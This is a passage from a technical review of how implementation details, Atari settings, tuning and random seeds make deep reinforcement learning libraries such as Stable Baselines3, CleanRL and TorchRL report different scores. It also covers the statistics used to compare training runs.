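| SAC critic learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so a warm-up of 25,000 steps covers 25 episodes and one of 100 steps covers a tenth of an episode. The thesis says at one point that Stable Baselines3 leaves out the noise that TD3 adds when it computes learning targets, but its list of settings shows the same target noise, 0.2, in all three libraries. Stable Baselines3 omits only the exploration noise by default.

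TorchRL's TD3 and SAC collect 1,000 steps and then make 1,000 updates, while Stable Baselines3 alternates one step with one update. Both take the same total number of steps and updates, but TorchRL's agent acts for 1,000 steps before it learns from any of them.

Settings with similar names can also have different meanings. TD3 and SAC compute targets using slowly changing copies of their networks. In Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, τ = 0.005 is the share of new weights mixed into the copy at each update. TorchRL's corresponding setting is 0.995, the share of the old copy that is kept. The two are equivalent, and Janssens converted between them. A researcher who entered 0.005 in TorchRL would replace 99.5% of the copy at every update, so the targets would barely lag behind the networks.

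PPO's minibatch settings can cause a similar problem. By default, Stable Baselines3 fixes the minibatch size at 64, while CleanRL fixes the number of minibatches at 32. With one environment and 2,048 steps per batch, both give 32 minibatches of 64. With eight environments, the batch grows to 16,384 steps, which Stable Baselines3 splits into 256 minibatches of 64 and CleanRL splits into 32 minibatches of 512. Over ten epochs, Stable Baselines3 makes 2,560 weight updates and CleanRL makes 320.

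Libraries also count timesteps differently when environments run in parallel. In Stable Baselines3, a step in each of eight environments counts as eight timesteps. In CleanRL's TD3 and SAC it counts as one, so a user who asks for a million timesteps gets eight million steps of experience. Janssens noticed this because running eight environments in parallel did not make CleanRL any faster. On a plot of return against timesteps, CleanRL's agent would seem to learn from far less data than it used. By default, OpenAI's PPO code runs as many Atari environments as the computer has processors, so the same command trains on different batch sizes on different machines.

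### Bugs, design choices and gaps in the papers

A bug is behaviour that the developers did not intend. CleanRL's step count is the clearest candidate among these differences, because few users who ask for a million steps expect eight million. The earlier treatment of time limits in Stable Baselines3's PPO is another candidate, since the developers changed it and described the new version as the proper one. The same treatment in the ICLR Blog Track team's program is not a bug in this sense, because the team chose it deliberately.

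Warm-up lengths, layer sizes and learning rates are design choices that users can see in the settings or code. Libraries also differ on details that the PPO paper leaves unspecified, such as starting weights and the handling of time limits, so no choice about them can contradict the paper. Stable Baselines3's value loss is harder to classify because the documentation describes value clipping as specific to OpenAI's implementation but does not mention that the library's own formula omits OpenAI's maximum. The omission could be a simplification or an oversight.

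Nikanjam and colleagues examined 761 items from Stack Overflow and GitHub, focusing on mistakes people make when they write an algorithm from scratch. They sorted the faults into those specific to reinforcement learning, those specific to neural networks, and general programming errors.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, instead studied people who use established libraries, mainly Stable Baselines3. They built a larger list of faults from 2,787 posts and code changes. They derived 15 ways to insert such faults into a program deliberately, and automated eight, so that developers could check whether their tests would catch them. The faults include a badly chosen warm-up length, missing gradient clipping and missing observation normalisation. By this list, TorchRL's PPO has a fault because it doesn't clip gradients, and a Stable Baselines3 user who forgets the normalisation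 wrapper may introduce a fault that CleanRL's design prevents.

However, whether an item on the list is a fault depends on the task, since a warm-up that suits one task can be wrong for another. Deciding what counts as a fault also takes judgement. Two of the researchers labelled each item, and before discussion their agreement was 0.546, where 1 is perfect and values below 0.667 are usually considered unreliable. It rose to 0.926 after they met to resolve their differences.

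Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, present a tool that looks for faults while a program trains. It monitors rewards, actions and network weights for symptoms such as an agent that keeps repeating the same action. In a test on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it diagnosed the faults in 83% of cases. In a separate study, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as without it. Such a tool can reveal that training has gone wrong, but two libraries can both train without any symptoms and still reach different scores.

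### Why reading the code cannot explain a difference in scores

Reading the code can sometimes show that a difference is harmless, as with the factor of one half in SAC's critic loss, or when it has no effect, as with value clipping when the option is off. It cannot show which of the remaining differences change the return, or by how much, because that depends on the task and the rest of the program.

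Janssens ran all nine programs and found that their scores often differed. Apart from brief trials of wrappers and parallel environments, he did not test the code differences one at a time, so his explanations are hypotheses. For example, TorchRL's PPO crashed in one of five runs on Walker2d and in one of five on Hopper, each under a different set of hyperparameters. Janssens suggests that the lack of gradient clipping may have contributed, which is plausible, but TorchRL also uses different starting weights and squashes its actions.

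Even with a single environment, the default PPO programs in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL handle time limits, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and value clipping differently. Each of these four details can follow either library, which gives 16 possible programs, and comparing the two libraries tests only two of them.

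## Experiments that change one implementation detail at a time

To find out which details change the score, researchers can build them all into one program and switch them on and off while everything else stays the same. Machine learning researchers call this an ablation study. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, used ablations to explain why PPO scores higher than its predecessor. (The conference version of the paper is called *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*.)

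### Removing PPO's undocumented details

PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), both try to keep each new policy close to the previous one, because data collected with the old policy is a poor guide to a very different one. TRPO limits the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two policies. PPO uses a clipped objective instead, and many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher scores.

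OpenAI's PPO code contained nine additions that its TRPO code lacked. The PPO code normalised and clipped the observations, scaled and clipped the rewards, clipped the value loss and the gradients, used orthogonal starting weights and tanh activations, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training.

Engstrom and colleagues tested four implementation details of PPO: value-loss clipping, reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate. Turning each one on or off gives 16 versions of PPO. They trained every version on Walker2d and on Humanoid, where the agent controls a simulated human body, with five seeds at each of several learning rates. Because versions may need different learning rates, they kept the one with the best average score for each version. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all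 three to reach its highest scores. They did not list value-loss clipping among the details that mattered.

They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for each score in the table.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
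| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

In the usual comparison, PPO has the additions and TRPO does not, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither program has the additions, PPO leads by only 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and its lead on Walker2d disappears. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the additions account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

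They also wrote that the choice between PPO and TRPO had no significant impact when both programs had the additions or both lacked them. That is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO's 224-point lead is larger than the 132 points PPO gained from the additions. However, the comparison may be slightly unfair to PPO, because the team took PPO's additions from OpenAI's code but searched for the best combination for TRPO and let TRPO's limit on the KL divergence change during training.

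Clipping mattered less than its reputation suggests. A version of PPO with the additions but no clipping scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat the version with clipping and no additions on all three tasks, although the margin on Walker2d was within the uncertainty. Schulman and colleagues had found that PPO without clipping did worse than a random policy. Tuning probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version to learning rates five to seven and a half times smaller than those for standard PPO. Smaller steps, like clipping, keep the new policy close to the old one.

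The additions changed PPO's behaviour as well as its scores. Clipping has no effect on the first weight update on a new batch, because the new and old policies are still identical and every probability ratio is 1. If that update raises the ratio of a good action to 1.5, the clipped objective is flat at that point and its gradient does not pull the ratio back. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded PPO's limit, with or without the additions. The KL divergence between successive policies kept rising during training without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

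### More than 50 choices in one program

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google applied the method on a much larger scale. They wrote one program that covers PPO and several related algorithms, with more than 50 implementation choices as settings. With every setting matched to OpenAI's code, it scored about as well as the PPO paper reported. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and the four-legged Ant.

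Varying all the settings at random did not work, because one bad value can stop an agent from learning. Varying a single setting can also mislead, because the best learning rate, for example, may depend on the minibatch size. The team therefore sorted the settings into eight groups whose members were likely to affect one another, and varied one group at a time along with the learning rate. All other settings stayed close to OpenAI's defaults, except that the program ran 256 environments in parallel.

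The team ran each configuration three times and used the median score. A run's score was its average return over all of training, which favors agents that learn quickly. The team judged each value of a setting by the 95th percentile of scores among all configurations that used it, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random configurations.

| Detail | Result |
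| --- | --- |
| Smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer | 66% higher score on Humanoid |
| Observation normalisation | crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Squashing actions with tanh instead of clipping them | slightly better overall, 30% better on HalfCheetah |
| Falling learning rate | 15% higher score on Ant, very small gains on three other tasks |
| Gradient clipping | small gain, whatever the threshold |
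| Advantage normalisation in each minibatch | little effect |
| Correct handling of time limits | no visible effect |
| Value-loss clipping | worse at every threshold |

The discount factor, the learning rate and the amount of experience collected between updates also mattered a great deal. The policy's starting weights surprised the team most, because papers rarely mention them. Agents learned fastest when the untrained policy ignored the observation and chose small actions around zero. A starting standard deviation of 0.5 for the actions worked best on every task except Hopper, whereas OpenAI's policy starts at 1.

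These results suggest which differences between libraries matter. Stable Baselines3's PPO leaves observation normalisation to the user and CleanRL's has it built in, so their default settings should give different scores on most of these tasks. TorchRL's PPO, as Janssens describes it, lacks both gradient clipping and the small weights in the policy's last layer, and the weights look like the more serious omission. How a library handles time limits probably doesn't matter on tasks like these, which all run for up to 1,000 steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the handling made no difference because the limit is so long, so their result may not apply to Reacher, which has a limit of 50 steps.

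They also compared PPO's objective with five alternatives in the same program. PPO did best on four tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. It still led on Humanoid and Ant when every objective had its best settings. The learning rule therefore also matters when the rest of the code is the same. However, the comparison did not include TRPO, and a starting configuration close to OpenAI's PPO defaults may have favoured PPO.

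The two teams disagree on some details. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed a falling learning rate to reach its highest scores, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found very small gains, or none, outside Ant. This may be because Engstrom and colleagues measured the final reward, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged reward over the whole run. A lower learning rate late in training has less effect on that average.

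The teams also got different results on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly lowered the score on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found that a related method, reward scaling, helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect the results differ because they switched off value-loss clipping for this experiment. If they are right, whether normalisation helps on Walker2d depends on another setting that many papers don't report.

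### Atari settings that change the task

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for choosing the starting state, a reward function, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Researchers define algorithms in these terms but test them on programs. Castro argues that papers seldom make clear which parts of the program correspond to which parts of the mathematics. Readers then don't know exactly which problem an agent solved, which makes it hard to predict whether the algorithm will work on another one.

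For Atari, the obvious match is that the screen is the state, the joystick positions are the actions, and the emulator supplies the transitions. Castro shows that the usual wrappers and options break this match at every point:

- Because the wrappers skip and stack frames, the agent's input is several screens at once. Each image in the stack also combines two consecutive frames by keeping the higher value of each pixel.
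- Most libraries remove joystick positions that have no separate effect in a game. Phoenix, for example, has eight actions instead of 18.
- Each game begins with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.
- Reward clipping makes a reward of 1,000 look the same as a reward of 1.
- An option can end the episode whenever the player loses a life, even though the game continues.

Castro concludes that a screen is an observation that reveals only part of the state. Stacking images can recover some of the missing information, such as the direction a ball is moving.

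To measure how much such settings matter, Castro trained Dopamine's DQN on Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers selected to predict results on the full collection. He changed the number of skipped frames, the number of stacked images, the action set and the life-loss option, with five runs for each setting. All of these changes could substantially alter DQN's performance. He presents the results as learning curves and doesn't give numbers for the sizes of the effects.

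The life-loss option is the most relevant to comparisons between libraries. It is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, which share the same wrappers. When the option is on, losing a life counts as the end of an episode, so DQN's learning target drops the value of the next state. If an agent loses the first of its five lives, the target leaves out everything it can expect to earn with the other four, just as if it had lost the game. With the option off, the target still includes those future rewards.

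A researcher who compares Dopamine's DQN with Stable Baselines3's under these defaults is therefore training the two agents on different tasks, so their scores could differ even if the learning code were identical. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL also use the fire-button wrapper by default, but Castro lists no such option for Dopamine or Gymnasium.

Differences like these are easier to remove than differences in the learning code, because a researcher who knows about them can give every agent the same wrappers. Castro's experiment covers one algorithm in one library, so it doesn't show whether PPO would respond the same way. He also compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, and found that their ranking could change with the choice of games. A change in ranking between two papers may therefore come from the games they used rather than from their code.

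### Two formulas for the temporal difference error

The mathematics can also leave the learning rule itself unclear. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the temporal difference error, which researchers have defined in two ways since the 1980s. It can be the gap between the learning target and the current estimate, or the change in the estimate from one update to the next. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call these the explicit and the implicit error:

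$$\delta^{e} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \qquad\qquad \delta^{i} = \frac{Q_{new}(s, a) - Q(s, a)}{\alpha}$$

Here α is the step size, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. If the program keeps its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, an update adds α times the explicit error to the entry. Suppose the estimate is 10, the target is 12 and α is 0.1. The explicit error is 2 and the new estimate is 10.2. The implicit error is the change in the estimate divided by α, 0.2 / 0.1, which is also 2.

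The two formulas can already disagree when the estimate is a weighted sum of features, Q = w · x, where x describes the state and action. The update now changes the weights by αδ<sup>e</sup>x, so the estimate changes by αδ<sup>e</sup>(x · x). Dividing by α gives

$$\delta^{i} = \delta^{e}\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

If x = (1, 2), then ‖x‖² = 5, and an explicit error of 2 corresponds to an implicit error of 10. Training on batches adds another source of disagreement, because each example also shifts the estimates for the others. Rojas and Lee could not derive a general relation between the errors for a neural network.

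They measured the gap instead. For DQN agents on Breakout, the gap was larger with a network of 6.7 million weights than with one of 0.4 million, and it shrank in both cases as learning settled. On a pendulum task, the gap was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear estimate. The Breakout result may partly reflect the choice of optimiser, which Rojas and Lee list among the possible causes. Adam rescales every gradient, so the change in an estimate divided by the step size may not resemble an error at all. The pendulum comparison changed several things at once, because the network trained on batches and the linear estimate did not.

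Ordinary DQN isn't affected, because it uses the error only to update its network, and the standard loss specifies the explicit version. The choice matters in algorithms that also use the error for something else. Some of these keep a running estimate of the average reward per step and adjust it by a multiple of the error after each update, so any gap between the two errors accumulates in that estimate.

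On Breakout, Rojas and Lee started this estimate at −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The explicit error could make the estimate diverge, while the implicit error kept it much steadier and led to significantly higher scores. On Pong, a related algorithm was stable with either error but scored higher with the implicit one. On HalfCheetah, the implicit error only slightly improved A2C, which uses the error to estimate the advantage.

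Pseudocode written for tabular methods can thus be read in two ways that give different results in a deep network, and a programmer could choose either without contradicting the paper. Rojas and Lee did not check whether existing libraries differ on this point, so their experiments identify only a possible cause of discrepancies between implementations.

### Tuning and simple baselines

Ablations sometimes show that a published ranking reflects how carefully researchers tuned each algorithm. In a case Castro recounts, researchers reported that their algorithm SimPLe beat Rainbow on a short version of the Atari benchmark, but another team later found that Rainbow was significantly stronger with proper tuning.

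In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, using ten algorithms that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. They tried about 200 configurations for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Their random and guided search varied many hyperparameters together rather than one at a time.

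In 92% of the 731 combinations the team examined, hyperparameters caused more variation in scores than random seeds did. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two caused about the same amount. The choice of configuration therefore matters most when some candidates are poor, as untested defaults may be.

The team checked this with d3rlpy, a library for learning from recorded data. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 matches the average return in the dataset, its default settings scored 0.47 across 25 environments that the team had held back. New defaults, which they derived from the best configurations on other environments, scored 0.70. Full tuning on each environment scored 0.93. (All three figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores.)

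For ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter overall, but on several datasets the number of predicted actions the agent carried out before predicting again mattered more. The effects of low-level implementation choices also varied by dataset. According to Omi and colleagues, an earlier team led by Kang had tested 20 such choices in three algorithms and attributed many reported gains to them rather than to each algorithm's central idea. Some of that team's recommendations did not carry over to the larger collection of datasets.

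Careful tuning also helped simple methods. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, often finished near the bottom in earlier comparisons, but after tuning it finished near the middle on the continuous-control datasets. On Atari, a version that copies only the higher-scoring episodes ranked first with 0.99, followed by plain cloning with 0.95 and the more elaborate CQL with 0.91. These differences are within the uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude only that CQL showed no advantage over copying. The Atari datasets were also small, with 100,000 states per game, and the team found that rankings transferred poorly between other kinds of data.

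Omi and colleagues report that tuning changed the ranking of algorithms on 49 datasets, with IQL overtaking BCQ. They compared the original implementations, run with published or closely matched hyperparameters, with their own tuned implementations. Because both the code and the tuning differed, either could have caused the new ranking.

A separate check on CQL partly supports the assumption that implementations are interchangeable. CQL came last in the team's continuous-control ranking, so they ran its original code on their datasets to see whether their own implementation was at fault. The original code scored about as well as theirs.

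### Interactions between details

If researchers change one detail, keep everything else fixed and run enough agents, they can show that the detail caused the change in score. But the result applies to one program on one task, and the same detail can have a different effect in another program.

On Humanoid, the additions to PPO raised PPO's score by 20% and TRPO's by 76%, although some of TRPO's gain may come from its extra tuning. A detail's effect can also shrink when researchers adjust other settings. Removing PPO's clipping did much less harm once Engstrom and colleagues had lowered the learning rate, so a researcher who kept the original rate could have concluded that clipping was essential.

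Testing every combination is impossible. Fifty choices with two options each allow more than a quadrillion programs, and even 250,000 agents cover a tiny fraction of them. The differences between two libraries may reinforce or cancel one another, so adding up their individual effects would not reliably predict the overall gap.

The number of runs also limits the conclusions. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each entry in their comparison of PPO and TRPO, but only five for each version and learning rate in the 16-way test. Castro used five runs per setting, and Rojas and Lee used four or eight. A few runs can reveal a large effect, such as an estimate that diverges, but the slight gain for A2C on HalfCheetah could easily be due to chance.

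## Random variation between training runs and the statistics used to allow for it

Deep reinforcement learning programs make random choices throughout training, so two runs of the same program usually end with different scores. If a researcher runs PPO five times in each of two libraries, the average scores will differ even if the two programs are equivalent. To tell whether the programs really differ, the researcher has to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

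### Identical programs that appeared to differ

An early demonstration comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, which weighs the gap between two averages against the spread within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, averaged over the whole of training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups do not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If the groups had carried the names of two libraries, this would have looked like strong evidence of a discrepancy. (The same paper also compares codebases, which is a separate experiment.)

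The experiment shows that such a split can occur, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper's description does not explain how the team chose this one.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often a test finds a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same program. They first compared two sets of five runs of the DDPG program from OpenAI's Baselines on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one DDPG program, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, wrongly found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time.

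A false positive rate of 5% or 10% is tolerable for a single comparison. But a study of five libraries on 20 tasks involves 200 pairwise comparisons, and at a 5% rate about ten of them would show a difference that does not exist. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold when researchers run many tests.

### Where the randomness comes from

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed the sources of randomness in DQN and wrote a program that controls all of them. Chance determines the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and the minibatches it draws from its replay memory. The environment can also be random. Newer versions of the Atari benchmark have "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose.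 Another source is graphics processors (GPUs), which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so change the rounding errors.

With every source of random variation controlled, all runs on the same machine ended with identical weights. The team then restored one source at a time and trained five agents for each on Breakout for 20 million steps. They tested every agent on 100 episodes without random exploration.

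| Source of randomness | Average final score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The GPU result is the most surprising because those five agents had the same starting weights, exploratory actions and minibatch choices, and differed only in rounding errors. After tens of thousands of steps, these errors led the agents to choose different actions. The agents then collected and trained on different experience, which made their actions differ further. The team calls this a cascading effect. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to it because the policy determines the data that the network learns from next.

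The order of the rows is less reliable than the overall finding, because five runs give a poor estimate of spread. Minibatches had the smallest effect on the final scores, but they produced the largest standard deviation, 33, when the team used each agent's best score during training. This was because one agent scored over 200. The sticky-action agents played a harder version of the game, so their low average cannot be compared with the others.

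Two runs with the same seed are identical only if the program controls every source of variation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained a Rainbow variant called DER 100 times on a set of Atari games, then repeated this with the same 100 seeds. The scores of the two sets were only weakly correlated. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) made training repeatable for a simulated drone that learns to hover. They removed the messaging software that usually connects the agent to the simulator, because its delays vary and an action can arrive several physics steps late. Five PPO runs with the same seed then had identical weights at every checkpoint, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of the average.

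A deterministic program repeats its results only on the same set-up. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions.

Using the same seeds doesn't help when comparing libraries either, because two libraries use their random numbers in a different order, so seed 1 gives them different starting weights and exploration. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds might favour one algorithm over another, and that it doesn't show how either would perform with other seeds.

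### Timing in parallel training

Some programs speed up training by separating the collection of experience from learning. In the IMPALA algorithm, for example, many actors play the game while a learner updates the network, and each actor picks up new weights whenever they are ready. This means an actor can receive a new policy in the middle of a sequence of steps. How often this happens depends on how fast the learner is compared with the actors, and therefore on the hardware.

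In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the learner's speed affects training. They trained two sets of IMPALA agents with the same hyperparameters and ten seeds each, but in one set they made the learner pause for a second after every update, as if it were running on a slower machine. During a sequence of 240 steps, an actor changed policy 12 to 13 times on average without the pause and once with it. The learning curves of the two sets were clearly different. The typical effect is probably smaller, because the team designed the experiment to exaggerate the problem, with small batches and long sequences, and ran it on only one environment.

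More runs do not remove this kind of variation. Differences between seeds tend to average out, but a slow learner affects every run on the same machine in the same way. A researcher who tests one library on a fast machine and another on a slow one could mistake a hardware effect for a difference in the code.

Cleanba, a platform by Huang and colleagues, avoids the problem by making the actors and the learner wait for each other. After the first few updates, the learner always trains on data from the second-latest policy, regardless of the machine's speed. Cleanba also treats the number of environments as a hyperparameter, separate from the number of processors. On Atari games, its learning curves were similar with one GPU and with eight, while those of moolib, another library with an IMPALA implementation, could differ considerably.

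### Intervals, averages and profiles

Agarwal and colleagues proposed statistics for studies that cover many tasks with few runs of each. They first put the scores from all tasks on one scale. On Atari this is usually the human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human tester.

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The stratified bootstrap estimates such an interval from the runs that the researchers already have. Suppose they ran an algorithm ten times on each of 26 games. For each game, a program draws ten scores at random from that game's ten, and may draw the same score more than once. It then calculates the summary statistic from all 260 draws. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95%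 of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that the program draws from each game separately, so every game keeps its weight. (This has nothing to do with value bootstrapping.)

Researchers also need a statistic to summarise the scores. Suppose an algorithm has eight normalised scores across several games: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 and 50. The mean is 6.75, almost entirely because of the score of 50. Such scores do occur, and two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on the game James Bond. The median is 0.65 and isn't affected by the size of the highest score, but it would also stay the same if the three lowest scores were all zero. The interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores, is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.6. One huge score can't dominate the IQM, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the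 median's because it uses more of the data.

A performance profile plots the fraction of runs that scored above each possible threshold. In the example, half of the runs are above 0.65 and a quarter are above 1. If one algorithm's curve is higher at every threshold, that algorithm is better throughout, but the curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN seems to do better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse below 2.

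### Probability of improvement

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one implementation beats a random run of another. For one task, with N runs of X and K runs of Y, it is

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(x_i, y_j)$$

where S is 1 if X's run has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. For a set of tasks, researchers average the result over the tasks.

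Suppose that five runs of library A score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and five runs of library B score 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. A's scores, from lowest to highest, beat one, two, three, four and five of B's scores. A therefore wins 15 of the 25 possible pairings, so a run picked at random from A's five has a 0.6 probability of outscoring one picked at random from B's.

A value of 0.5 means that neither implementation tends to win. The measure ignores the size of a win, so the result would still be 0.6 if A's best run had scored 1,800. Agarwal and colleagues treat a difference as significant if the confidence interval lies entirely above 0.5. They used the measure to check published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Several algorithms reported to improve on an earlier one had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating it, and one had a 40% to 50% chance.

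### What a handful of runs can show

Agarwal and colleagues tested how often small studies mislead by training five algorithms 100 times each on a short version of the Atari benchmark, with 26 games and two to three hours of play per game. They then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a study with three, five or ten runs might have reported. Many published medians were far from those in the larger experiment. The published scores had ranked OTR above DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

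They also compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to confirm a 25% improvement and 100 runs to confirm a 10% improvement. When they didn't raise the scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. They needed far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

Small studies also miss real differences. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant by Welch's t-test (p = 0.1). They calculated that a comparison with five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size. With ten runs each, the gap was significant (p = 0.0037).

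A standard formula gives the number of runs that a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number. In the invented example, libraries A and B have averages of 14 and 13 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If the true difference is one point, it would take nearly 160 runs of each to detect it reliably. Five runs of each can reliably detect only differences of more than six points, almost half the average score.

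Studies from 2026 confirm that five runs are often too few:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. It takes 16 runs per method to confirm a gain of five percentage points, 44 for three points and 99 for two.
- *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on grid-world tasks. Its three pilot seeds could only have supported a gap of about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all would take 93 seeds.
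- In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a five-seed test found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines, but a test with 15 seeds did, against every baseline. A simulation put the five-seed test's chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference at 33%.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight robot-safety tasks to measure how uncertainty shrinks with more runs. The 95% interval averaged ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further runs helped less, so the team chose ten for its main results. However, three runs can give a narrow interval by chance. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three happened to agree.

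Researchers disagree about which method to use when there are few runs. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, while *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons and t-based intervals where the data suit them. The choice depends partly on whether the comparison covers one task or many. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single game often needed more than 30 runs to be accurate, while those for a summary of 26 games were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

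### What an equivalence test would require

Failing to find a significant difference does not establish that two implementations are interchangeable, because the study may have had too few runs to detect one. For libraries A and B, a t-test gives p = 0.63, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points, so A could be anywhere from 28% worse than B to 43% better.

An ordinary test assumes no difference until the data show one, while an equivalence test assumes a difference that matters until the data rule it out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the procedure for training runs. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the negative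 margin and one to show that it is below the positive margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. If the interval lies only partly inside, the result is inconclusive.

Libraries A and B would fail this test with a margin of two points, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from −2.7 to 4.7. Even if the two libraries were identical, an 80% chance of passing would require about 17.1σ²/δ² runs of each, where δ is the margin. That is about 43 runs of each for a margin of two points and about 172 for a margin of one point.

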